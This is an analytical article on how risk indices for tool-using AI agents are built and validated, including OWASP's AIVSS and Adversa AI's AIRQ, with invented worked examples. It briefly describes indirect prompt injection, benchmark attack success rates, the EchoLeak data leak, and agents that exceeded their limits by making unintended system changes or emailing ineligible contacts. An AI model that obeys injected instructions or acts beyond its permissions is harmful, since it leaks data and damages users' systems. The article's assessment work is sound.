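# Measuring and validating risk indices for tool-using AI agents

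## What a risk index for a tool-using agent measures

A risk index for AI agents is a rule that combines several measured properties of an agent (the tools it can call, the permissions it holds, how far it acts without a person's approval, and the safeguards around it) into one risk score. Organisations that run many agents want such scores to decide which agents to examine first and whether to approve new ones, and insurers want them to set premiums. Several indices appeared in 2026. Testing whether an index's scores correspond to the harm that agents later cause is a separate task from building the index, and it requires first specifying what the score is supposed to measure.

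### How a tool-using agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes a tool-using agent when surrounding code lets it pursue a task over several steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software such as a shell, a browser, a database or an email account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides such a system into the model, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the tools, and the scaffolding (the code that carries text between the other parts). Many authors call the scaffolding the harness.

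An accounts assistant, invented here as an example, can search a firm's mailbox, read its payments database and send email. A clerk asks it to tell a supplier when the firm will pay invoice 4471. The harness sends this instruction to the model, together with the system prompt and a description of the tools. The model requests a mailbox search for "4471". The harness runs the search and adds the supplier's email to the model's input. The model then requests a database lookup, which returns a payment date of 14 March. Next it requests an email to the supplier giving that date. Once the mail tool confirms delivery, the model writes a short reply to the clerk and stops. This sequence is one run, a complete attempt at one task from instruction to stop. Some papers call it an episode or a trajectory. The number of runs in a period is a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which one counts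 incidents.

Much of what could go wrong in this run depends on things outside the model. Anyone who knows the firm's address can send it mail, which the harness will pass to the model. A hostile sender could hide a line in an invoice asking for a list of all unpaid bills, an attack called indirect prompt injection. An agent's attack surface is the set of inputs through which an outsider can influence it. Its blast radius is the damage it could do with the access it has. The assistant can leak payment data with a read-only database account, and with write access it can also replace a supplier's bank details with a thief's. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scoring proposal with examples from finance, rates the impact of read-only information retrieval at 1 and that of direct write access to a trading system, without human confirmation, at 10. Ezell and colleagues count excessive tool access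 among the causes of incidents, and describe an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats deployment as the point at which a model's capability gains authority, through real sessions, permissions and users. The effect of deployment conditions can be tested experimentally. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 415 synthetic contact records, only fourteen of them eligible for a quarterly email. A manager then sent the agent six messages pressing it to reach more people. With the eligibility rules in the system prompt, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. Without the rules, but with the same model, records and messages, it did so in 13 of 15. (The abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first condition, which is the result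 with three messages.) This is a small study by a single author, and no email left the sandbox, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide.

Voroshilov claims in the subtitle that deployment practice, "not model capability", determines whether an agent complies. The comparison used only one model, so it cannot establish the claim about capability. In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the same 450 attack tasks, all indirect prompt injections, on three models in three harnesses. Attacks succeeded in 58.81% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, 49.11% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.44% with Claude Opus 5, while the average success rates of the three harnesses differed by at most 5.41 percentage points. But attacks that entered through network access and aimed to destroy part of the system succeeded against Opus 5 in 17 of 30 runs, including all ten under the Claude Code harness.

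These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because every run contained an attack, and Kuang and colleagues kept an attack only if it had worked in at least two of three trial replays. They are more useful for comparisons. The route of an attack also affects its success. In *AgentS4D* (2026), another benchmark, covertly embedded instructions succeeded 98.66% of the time when they arrived through external skills (add-on packages for an agent) and 46.53% of the time through tool services. An index that omits either the model or its surroundings will miss a large part of the variation in attack success.

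### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition on which recent work about agents still builds. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each line of the answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set:

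R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. For the accounts assistant the list might begin with two scenarios, again with invented figures. In one, the assistant sends a supplier the wrong date; this happens once in 1,000 runs and costs €40 of a clerk's time. In the other, it leaks the list of unpaid bills, once in 1,000,000 runs, at a cost of €40,000. Multiplying probability by damage gives 4 cents per run in both cases. Over 10,000 runs a year, though, the firm should expect about ten wrong dates, which it will hardly notice, and faces a 1% chance of a leak that could cost it a customer. Kaplan and Garrick reject the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason. They hold that a single number is too small a concept for risk and prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of reaching or exceeding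 it.

An index still reduces that curve to one number. This can be reasonable if its users know what the number leaves out, which is often likelihood. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a risk from a hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. In their notation, a hazard is a set of pairs ⟨sᵢ, xᵢ⟩, with no probability. An inventory of an agent's tools, data and permissions is close to such a set, because it describes what could happen and how bad that would be but contains little about how often. By this definition, much of what is called agent risk scoring is hazard scoring with some allowance for safeguards.

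Here, "frequency" means the outcome of repeated trials, and "probability" means a state of knowledge. Six incidents in 100,000 runs is a frequency. A score for an agent that has never run can only be a probability, and two assessors with different information may reasonably disagree about it.

### Agents, vulnerabilities and single runs

An index in the sense above scores a deployed agent, meaning the model, harness, tools and permissions as one organisation runs them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, contact with outside parties, persistent memory and weak governance. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts agents into tiers. It places its worked example, a typical tool-using agent that a person supervises without approving every step, in Tier 3, High Risk. The agent averages only 2.08 across all dimensions,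 but its tier is decided by two dimensions that score 3, its reach into other systems and the paths by which data can leave. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* covers similar topics through seven questions about identity, logging, user control and safeguards, and returns a list of risks and mitigations without a score.

Software security has long used scores with a narrower scope, each covering a single vulnerability in one product, wherever that product runs. A prominent example in an agent is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which let an outsider extract private information from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email containing malicious instructions.

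A still narrower index scores one action or one run. A monitor, often a second model, rates each tool call as the agent makes it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up run of four steps with monitor scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, where higher means riskier. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 would stop that run at the third step. Scoring the whole run also requires choosing how to combine the four scores, since their maximum is 0.97 and their mean is 0.39.

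The accounts assistant shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose that it runs on a product with a flaw like EchoLeak, that its database account is read-only, and that a clerk approves each outgoing message. An index might put the agent in a medium band. The flaw is still graded critical, because its severity grade doesn't depend on the clerk's approval. The run about invoice 4471 scores low at every step because nobody attacked it. If the firm drops the approval step, the agent's index score should rise, while the flaw's grade and the monitor's scores for an identical run stay the same. If a hostile email arrives, the monitor's score for a single step jumps to 0.97 without any change to the agent's configuration. If the vendor repairs the flaw, much of the agent's risk remains, because a model can follow a stranger's instructions even when the product has no catalogued defect.

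All of these scores can be correct at once, but testing one against evidence about another can mislead. For example, a benchmark of agents under attack does not by itself validate a risk index for deployed agents, because incidents in deployment also depend on how often people attack the agents and what the agents can access.

### Ranks, grades and probabilities

Scores differ in the kind of quantity they report as well as in what they rate, and EchoLeak has three kinds. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity grade of 9.3, or "critical", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The other two numbers come from a statistical model, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). According to CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro*, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation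 of a flaw within the next 30 days, and adds a percentile that compares this estimate with those for other flaws. For EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a probability of 0.0717 and a percentile of 0.94388, both dated 16 November 2026. The flaw therefore ranked above roughly 94% of the others but had only about a 7% chance of observed exploitation in the following month, so mistaking the percentile for a probability would overstate that chance about thirteenfold.

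The percentile is an object's rank relative to others. The severity grade is an ordered category for how bad the consequences could be. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, the guidance of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), CVSS, which grades the severity of software flaws, "is not a measure of risk". NVD staff grade only a flaw's innate characteristics, not the user's environment. When a vendor withholds all details, they assume the worst and assign 10.0, so a top grade sometimes reflects missing information. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, repeats a warning from the organisation that maintains CVSS against using the score alone to assess risk.

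A ranking is enough to decide which agents to review first. If a security team has time to examine ten agents this quarter, it needs the ten riskiest at the top of the list, and the size of the gaps between them hardly matters. *AgentRiskBOM* makes a similarly limited claim for its score, which is meant to sort agents, show what drives their risk and make changes in deployment visible, but not to replace expert review.

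Approving a deployment takes more than a ranking, which shows how agents compare but not whether any of them is safe enough to use. A grade can support the decision if its boundaries have a fixed meaning, such as "can alter payment records without approval". But Kaplan and Garrick argue that a risk is acceptable only together with its benefits, and only if no other option offers the same benefits at less risk, so a grade alone is not enough. By that test, the accounts assistant should not have write access to the payments database, however small the probability of misuse, because it can answer suppliers without that access.

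Insurers need probabilities and amounts of money to set a price. The two invented scenarios for the assistant come to 8 cents per run, or €800 over 10,000 runs, and an insurer could add a margin for uncertainty to that figure. More generally, Zhao and colleagues say that insurers, certifiers and those who approve deployments need a stated loss, the evidence for it and its uncertainty before the agent acts. A label of "high" provides none of these unless someone has tied it to observed rates.

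### An invented fleet and what a validation must answer

A numerical example makes the tests concrete. The fleet below is invented, and so is every figure in it. A company runs 100 tool-using agents, sorts them into three bands by means of a risk index, and observes them for a year. An incident is an event in which an agent's action harmed a real party; a near miss, in which an agent crossed a boundary set for it but harmed nobody, does not count. (Other definitions of an incident are wider.)

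| Band (invented data) | Agents | Runs | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 30 | 300,000 | 6 | 2.0 |
| High | 10 | 100,000 | 6 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 1.5 |

The medium and high bands had six incidents each, but the high band had only a third as many runs, so its incident rate per run is three times as high.

Part of validating an index is checking whether its inputs cover the scenarios that matter and whether its rule combines them sensibly. This check requires no incident data. For example, an index that only counted tools would rank an agent with ten read-only tools above an agent with one tool that can move money. Validation also measures discrimination, the degree to which agents or runs with higher scores have more incidents. In the fleet, incident rates rise from each score band to the next, as they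 should, but fifteen incidents are weak evidence of this pattern.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed incident rates. An index can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If the company had predicted a tenth of the observed rate in every band, the bands would still be in the right order, but an insurer that set premiums from those predictions would collect a tenth of what it paid out.

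An index can also lose stability over time through drift, which is a change in the agent, its tools, its users or its attackers that alters what a given score means. Suppose that in July the company's supplier replaces the model behind all 100 agents but leaves every tool and permission as it was. An index built only from tools and permissions would return the same scores in August as in June. However, on a fixed set of attack tasks used by Kuang and colleagues, changing the model moved the average success rate from 4.44% to 58.81%.

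## How current indices turn an agent's properties into a score

To build a risk index, designers choose which properties of an agent to rate, write a scale for each and set a rule for combining the ratings. The rule can affect the score as much as the ratings do. The security organisation OWASP changed the formula of its agent index between two versions, and its score for one flaw rose from 5.0 to 9.7 out of 10, almost entirely because of that change.

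### The inputs to OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores one vulnerability in one agent. The first input is the flaw's severity on CVSS v4.0, the scale for software flaws described earlier. An assessor answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges the attack needs, whether a user must act, and what damage follows to the system and to others connected to it. OWASP explains that the CVSS calculator assigns each combination of answers to a group, starts from the score experts set for that group, and subtracts a little if the case is milder than the group's worst.

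The second input is a set of ten factors that describe the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The table condenses the version 0.8 rubric and applies it to the accounts assistant from the previous section, set up to send email without a clerk's approval. The ratings in the last column are invented.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed paths | Acts alone in production | 1 |
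| Tools | Read-only or none | Read and write, tightly scoped | Broad, with high authority | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Used for retrieval, not execution | Drives planning and tool use | 1 |
| Context | None | Narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules | Bounded, with strict guardrails | High, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Full traceability | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
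| Memory | None | Within a session | Across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Fixed | Limited switches | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Other agents | None | One or two known agents | Complex orchestration | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Own prompts or settings | Own tools, control flow or code | 0 |

The assistant's factors sum to 5.0 out of a possible 10. All ten factors count equally, so the ability to rewrite its own code would add as much to the sum as long-term memory.

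### From averaging to uplift

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Its calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first step raises the flaw's severity score part of the way to the top of the scale, and the more "agentic" the system is, the larger the increase. OWASP justifies this with the example of a database flaw of severity 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor, although the technical defect is identical.

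The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of one. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, arguing that turning a demonstration into an attack takes little work because exploits are often ordinary text. The mitigation factor defaults to 1.00, the value for weak or absent safeguards, and drops to 0.83 for partial safeguards and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

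Suppose the accounts assistant has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and a working exploit exists. The uplift is 5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.4, and the AIVSS score is 7.4. AIVSS uses the CVSS severity bands, in which Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0, so this flaw is High. If a clerk has to approve each email, the autonomy rating falls to 0 and the score falls to 6.9, which is Medium. The rubric doesn't rule out counting the same approval again as a partial mitigation, which would give 5.8. If the assistant sends email without approval but no exploit is known, the score is 6.3.

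Version 0.5 had a simpler rule:

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

OWASP weighted the flaw and the agent equally on the principle that both matter equally. This can give a severe flaw a moderate score when the agent has few agentic properties. In one OWASP example, an attacker slips malicious code into an open-source library, and the code takes over the host machine as soon as the agent starts. CVSS rates this 9.3. Version 0.5 gives the agent a factor sum of only 1.0, because its abilities play almost no part in the attack. Averaging the two and applying the multiplier gives 5.0, or Medium. OWASP defended this as a correct moderation of the CVSS score, even though the attacker still controls the host.

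Version 0.8 gives the same scenario 9.7. OWASP had also raised the factor sum to 6.5, so the two published scores differ for two reasons. The fifth column of the next table separates them by putting the old ratings into the new formula, a calculation that OWASP does not make. (The two sets of factors also differ slightly, since natural language replaced "goal-driven planning" in version 0.8.)

| Worked example | CVSS | v0.5 factor sum | v0.5 score | v0.5 ratings in the v0.8 formula | v0.8 factor sum | v0.8 score |
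|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a library | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| False data fed to a water-treatment agent | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Gradual manipulation of an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

For the malicious library, the formula accounts for 4.4 of the 4.7 points. For the manipulated assistant, it accounts for about half the rise, and higher ratings account for the rest.

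The two rules also respond differently to changes in the agent. Under version 0.5, one more factor point adds about 0.49 to the score of any flaw. Under version 0.8, the same point adds 0.77 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 but only 0.07 to one with 9.3, because less of the scale remains above the higher score. Severe flaws therefore bunch at the top of the scale in version 0.8. OWASP's ten worked examples run from 3.0 to 8.7 in version 0.5 and from 7.1 to 10.0 in version 0.8, which rates seven of them Critical.

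In version 0.8, the AIVSS score can fall below the CVSS score only once mitigations are counted. OWASP's example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9 without mitigations. Strong mitigations would multiply the AIVSS score by 0.67, lowering it to 6.6. OWASP calls this factor a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and wants to calibrate it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

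OWASP also advises users to treat scores within a band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 call for the same priority, and not to average scores across flaws. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, as with the manipulated assistant, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. An agent with twelve flaws gets twelve scores and no total. OWASP proposes that a committee classify the agent as a whole, using the scores and its own judgement.

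### What OWASP and others offer as evidence for AIVSS

In version 0.5, the AIVSS team set the factor ratings through internal discussions. OWASP presents the ten resulting scores as a ranking of agent risks, but also states that it "adjusted" the factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking". Agreement between the scores and the ranking is therefore not evidence for the formula. The arithmetic is also unreliable, since the individual ratings add up to less than the stated sum in seven of the ten examples. The ratings for tool misuse add up to 7.0 rather than the stated 8.5, and using 7.0 would lower its score from 8.7 to 8.0. The three examples in the table above add up correctly.

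Version 0.8 corrects the arithmetic and adds a survey from December 2025, in which the project asked its expert contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. OWASP describes the result as "an external validation signal", but people who helped to write the framework are not external to it. The contributors put access control violations first, followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, those three come third (tied with the malicious library), seventh and last. This comparison gives the formula little support, though it is a loose one because contributors ranked whole categories, while each worked example scores one scenario within a category.

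OWASP also notes that the average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale. It interprets this narrow spread as a sign that the risks are interdependent, and uses it to justify "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach". But the averages could equally have converged because respondents disagreed with one another, and the formula gives all ten factors equal weight.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), written outside the AIVSS project, makes more searching use of the index. It examines the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol protects purchases through signed authorisations called mandates. It does not protect the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that shape a purchase before the signature, so an attacker who manipulates them can obtain a valid signature on a purchase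 the user did not want.

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats and five deployment architectures, and scored each threat separately for every architecture it applied to. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one architecture. Since no complete public deployment existed, the team built a testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together cover all eight. The demonstrations show that the High threats are feasible, but not that they are more feasible or more harmful than the other 40, which the attacks did not target.

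Aviv and colleagues also asked eight raters to score threats independently, to see whether experts reproduce the severity bands. A useful score requires this agreement, since a band that depends on who assigns it cannot guide anyone. However, agreement does not show whether the bands correspond to harm, because raters using the same rubric can all repeat its mistakes.

### How AIRQ scores a whole product

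The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), from the security vendor Adversa AI, rates agents as products. It uses each product's default configuration, so two firms that buy the same product start from the same score even if one has locked it down. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* credits industry contributors and reviewers. Its co-authors Alex Polyakov and Eugene Neelou also worked on AIVSS, Polyakov as a founding member of the project and Neelou as a contributor to v0.5. Agreement between the two indices would therefore be weaker evidence of their validity than agreement between independently developed indices.

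AIRQ rates attack surface (A), blast radius (B) and defence controls (D). A and B run from 1 to 10, and D runs from 0 to 15.

To calculate A, the rater gives each of ten factors a base score from 0 to 4. Tool execution has the largest weight, at 15%, followed by external data at 14% and direct user input at 12%. The other seven, including memory, planning and configuration, have weights between 7% and 10%. The rater then adds a penalty for published evidence against that agent: 0.5 for an attack described in theory, 1.0 for one demonstrated in a controlled setting, 1.5 for a catalogued vulnerability with a CVSS score below 7, and 2.0 for a catalogued vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or higher, a documented real-world incident, or an attack that needs no action by the user. No factor's score can exceed 5. A is the weighted average of the factor scores, rescaled to a maximum of 10.

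B is a weighted average of six factors that describe what a hijacked agent could do. Code execution and network access count for 20% each. File access, credentials, authority to act without approval, and access to deployment systems count for 15% each.

D is the unweighted sum of five ratings, each from 0 to 3, for input filters, isolation of the agent's environment, limits on its actions, output filters and monitoring. If a user can switch off the approval step with one click or one setting, the rating for action limits cannot exceed 1, however detailed the permissions are.

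The composite is

AIRQ = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

An invented coding agent illustrates it. The agent has a shell confined to its working directory (2), can read and write files in one project (2), has unrestricted outbound network access with some protection for internal servers (3), cannot reach credentials (0), acts through approval gates (2) and cannot deploy software (0). Applying the weights gives 1.6 out of 4, so B = 4. It runs in a container without network restrictions (1), its approval gates have a one-click bypass (1), it keeps basic logs (1) and it has no input or output filters, so D = 3. If its attack-surface factors average 4 out of 5, then A = 8 and

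AIRQ = 4 × (8 × 3/7 + 5) / (8 + 5) = 2.59

Adversa AI labels scores below 3 "critical risk". If the vendor raised D to 7, which Adversa AI regards as adequate, the fraction would equal 1 and the score would equal B, which is 4.00. At D = 12, the score would be 5.76. When D is above 7, a larger attack surface raises the score.

A higher AIRQ score is better, yet a larger blast radius (B) raises it. If the same agent could do twice as much damage (B = 8) with the same weak defences, its score would double to 5.19 and its label would change to "low risk". The score rises with capability because it is meant to measure what Adversa AI calls "AI Risk Appetite", or how much capability an organisation can take on given the agent's defences. It therefore does not measure expected harm, which grows with blast radius.

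### Evidence tiers and the minimum attack surface

AIRQ caps each defence rating according to the quality of the evidence for it. A control can earn the full 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, for instance through published tests or open source code. Detailed vendor documentation allows at most 2 points, an inference from the product's architecture allows at most 1, and a control with no evidence gets 0. Adversa AI accepts that this penalises closed products with strong defences, because it wants the burden of proof to fall on vendors.

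The attack-surface penalties work in the opposite direction. A popular agent collects them as researchers publish work on it, while an agent that nobody has studied receives none. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), the report on the June 2026 results, warns that a clean record should count as "unexamined, not safe", but the formula still gives the unexamined agent a lower A.

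An agent receives an A of at least 4.8, whatever its weighted average, if it takes in content from strangers, can read private data and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". The accounts assistant qualifies because it reads suppliers' mail, can look up payment records and sends email. Having a clerk approve each message would not remove the minimum, because the rule depends only on what the agent can do, and mitigations count toward D instead.

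The minimum addresses a general weakness of weighted averages, which is that mild ratings on some factors can offset a severe rating on another. Even at its worst rating, the tool execution factor contributes only 1.5 of A's 10 points. But the minimum does little to distinguish products, because 98 of the 100 agents in the June edition have all three properties, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*.

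### The June 2026 results

Neelou and colleagues divided the 100 agents into four groups, with boundaries at A = 5 and D = 7:

| Group | Attack surface | Defences | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Giants | High | Weak | 40% |
| Tight Operators | Low | Strong | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Low | Weak | 16% |
| Fortified Leaders | High | Strong | 11% |

The invented coding agent would be an Exposed Giant, like many real ones. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer have the largest attack surfaces and blast radii of the ten classes, and the weakest defences. Help Net Security reports that every computer-operating agent scored zero for output filters. Neelou told the outlet that employees often adopt such products without a procurement review. The best-defended classes, office copilots and agents for business processes, also have smaller blast radii. Agents in the Fortified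 Leaders group get most of their protection from the surrounding enterprise platform, through features such as role-based access and the separation of customers' data, which often predate the agent.

About 37% of the agents have good logs but weak controls to prevent harm, and 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. The most quoted result is that 83% of claimed defences lack public verification. Neelou explained that verification here means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents, so the figure does not show whether the defences work.

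Two other findings sound more predictive than they are. Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variance in blast radius. Both are ratings, and blast radius is calculated from ratings of code execution, file access and similar powers that agents exercise through tools, so a strong association is almost inevitable. They also report that sandboxing cuts "residual risk" by a factor of about 2.6, and isolation in a cloud or container by about 6. These factors come from the same assessments of 100 products, not from counts of incidents before and after sandboxing. They may point in the right direction, since isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but a buyer shouldn't expect six times fewer incidents.

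The report also advises scoring every agent twice, once as shipped and once as the customer has configured it. This advice is easier to accept, because the same platform's two scores can differ by several points, which is more than the gaps between classes of agents. An organisation therefore learns little about its own installation from a product's published score, and would need to repeat the assessment.

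### What Adversa AI offers as evidence for AIRQ

Adversa AI describes a mostly automated pipeline in which AI systems collect public documents about an agent, build a profile and compute the scores. Two automated critics then check each score against its cited evidence, and people review whatever the critics flag and approve the final list. Adversa AI says that repeated runs on the same evidence give extremely close base scores. This consistency is useful, but the scores can still be wrong if the pipeline misreads the evidence the same way each time. The company acknowledges that two raters may reach different base scores and that its weights "encode an editorial judgment".

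To validate the evidence penalties, Adversa AI describes a check that compares two factors with a base score of 4. The one with a catalogued vulnerability should score higher than the one with no published research, and the formula gives them 5 and 4 respectively. This confirms that the arithmetic works as its designers intended. A second check maps each of OWASP's ten agent risks to at least one AIRQ factor, so the questionnaire has no obvious gap relative to that list. Neither check compares scores with what happened to agents in use.

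A documented incident adds 2.0 to a factor's score, so an agent that had an incident last year has a higher A this year partly for that reason. A test of whether A predicts incidents must use scores from before those incidents, or the index will appear to predict events that its raters had already counted.

### Letting the highest ratings decide

Instead of averaging, an index can let the most worrying ratings determine the result. The TrustX framework (ARC) rates agents on twelve dimensions and puts its worked example in the High Risk tier because of two high ratings, despite a moderate average. This kind of rule prevents harmless properties from masking a dangerous one. But it separates agents poorly when many share the same worst rating, which is likely in a market where nearly every agent reads untrusted content and can send data out.

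*Recursive Governance*, the scoring proposal for finance, rates an agent's impact, autonomy and tools, and sorts the tools into four classes by severity. Because there are only three inputs, a reviewer can quickly trace a score back to its cause. However, the inputs overlap. The top impact rating, for unconfirmed write access to a trading system, already implies a powerful tool and high autonomy, so changing one permission could change more than one rating.

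The table compares the designs whose formulas appear in full above.

| Index | What it scores | Inputs | Combination rule | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS v0.5 | One flaw in one agent | CVSS score, ten agent factors, state of exploitation | Average of flaw and agent scores, times threat multiplier | Ten worked examples with ratings adjusted to a chosen ranking |
| AIVSS v0.8 | One flaw in one agent | The same kinds of input, plus strength of mitigations | CVSS score plus uplift, times mitigation factor | Ten worked examples; contributor survey |
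| AIRQ | One product as shipped | Ten attack-surface, six blast-radius and five defence ratings | B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5), with a minimum for A | Checks of arithmetic and coverage; automated review of each score |

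## Whether the score's construction is sound

An index has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure. Incident records can provide evidence of this, but an organisation can find many faults with only the rubric and a calculator, by changing one input, recomputing the score and checking whether the result makes sense. Passing this check does not show that the index predicts anything, but an index that fails will misplace some agents, and collecting more incident records will not correct that.

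### Direction

If an agent gains a dangerous power and nothing else changes, its risk score should get worse. To check this, an assessor writes down which way the score should move when each input changes, and then varies the inputs one at a time.

AIRQ fails this check on blast radius. In the previous section's example, doubling blast radius (B) from 4 to 8 raised the score of the invented coding agent (A = 8, D = 3) from 2.59 ("critical risk") to 5.19 ("low risk").

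The designers intend the score to rise with capability because it is meant to measure risk appetite. This aim is coherent, since a buyer choosing between two equally well-defended products may well prefer the one that can do more.

But according to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, the score should also penalise unprotected capability, and the formula instead rewards a larger blast radius. With no defences (D = 0) and A = 8, doubling B from 4 to 8 doubles the score from 1.54 to 3.08. Adversa AI notes that A and B are coupled in practice, since a feature such as a shell adds to both, but the problem remains when both rise. If the coding agent's attack surface rose to the maximum of 10 while its blast radius doubled, it would still score 4.95.

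Removing a safeguard can improve the score too. Suppose the vendor removes the coding agent's approval step. The agent's rating for autonomous action rises from 2 to 4, which raises B to 4.75, and its rating for action controls falls from 1 to 0, which lowers D to 2. If A stays at 8, the score rises from 2.59 to 2.66.

The band labels also conflict with the designers' own account of which tools are risky. Adversa AI describes a code completion tool that has no shell or web access and cannot write files as near-minimum risk. Such a tool has a blast radius (B) of about 1. At B = 1, no combination of A and D gives a score above 1.76, so the tool falls in the "critical risk" band. A label such as "supports little capability" would describe a low score correctly. A security team deciding which agents to examine first should ignore the composite and read A, B and D separately, because the bands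 for those three run in the right direction.

### Dominance

A sum without an upper limit lets many harmless items outweigh one dangerous item. The formula in *Recursive Governance* is an example. It adds the weights of all tools to impact × autonomy, with a weight of 0.5 for a read-only internal tool and 5 for a tool with irreversible effects. A hypothetical agent that looks things up through 60 read-only endpoints, with the lowest impact and autonomy, scores 1 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 31. A second hypothetical agent, which executes trades that a person can stop only before a timeout, scores 10 × 2 + 5 = 25. The formula therefore rates the read-only agent as riskier than the one that can lose the firm's money.

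The same thing happens in the paper's simulated inventory of 17 agents. Under the simple formula, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores 32 and comes eighth, ahead of three agents that the paper places in the middle tier.

Their remedy caps the tool score at 20 and blends it with the rest:

R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

The invented lookup agent now scores 8.6 and the trading agent 14.0, which is the right order. However, the middle tier starts at 15.2, so both agents fall in the lowest tier. Agents in that tier need only pass checks on the distribution of their outputs before deployment, while top-tier agents must undergo prompt injection tests. An agent that can make irreversible trades would skip those tests because its low autonomy rating offsets the highest possible impact rating.

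*Recursive Governance* also claims to prove that "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier", on the grounds that the tool term adds at most 8 points and leaving the lowest tier takes 15.2. The claim holds for agents with little impact or autonomy, but not for agents near a boundary. Giving the trading agent ten read-only dashboards raises its tool score from 5 to 10 and R from 14.0 to 16.0, which moves it up a tier although it can do no more damage. A dominance check should therefore add harmless items to agents just below a boundary as well as to agents at the bottom of the scale.

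### Arithmetic on ordinal grades

Most ratings in these indices are ordinal, meaning they rank options without fixing the distance between them. On the autonomy scale in *Recursive Governance*, 2 means that a person can intervene before an action executes, and 3 means that a person reviews the logs daily. Level 3 is plainly riskier, but multiplying by the rating treats it as 1.5 times as risky, which the scale doesn't justify.

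Recoding the levels shows whether a ranking depends on such assumptions. Suppose one agent has impact 10 and autonomy 2, and another has impact 6 and autonomy 3. Their products are 20 and 18. Replacing the autonomy codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 keeps the levels in the same order but changes the products to 20 and 24, which reverses the ranking. Both sets of codes fit the written definitions equally well, so the definitions alone cannot determine which agent is riskier.

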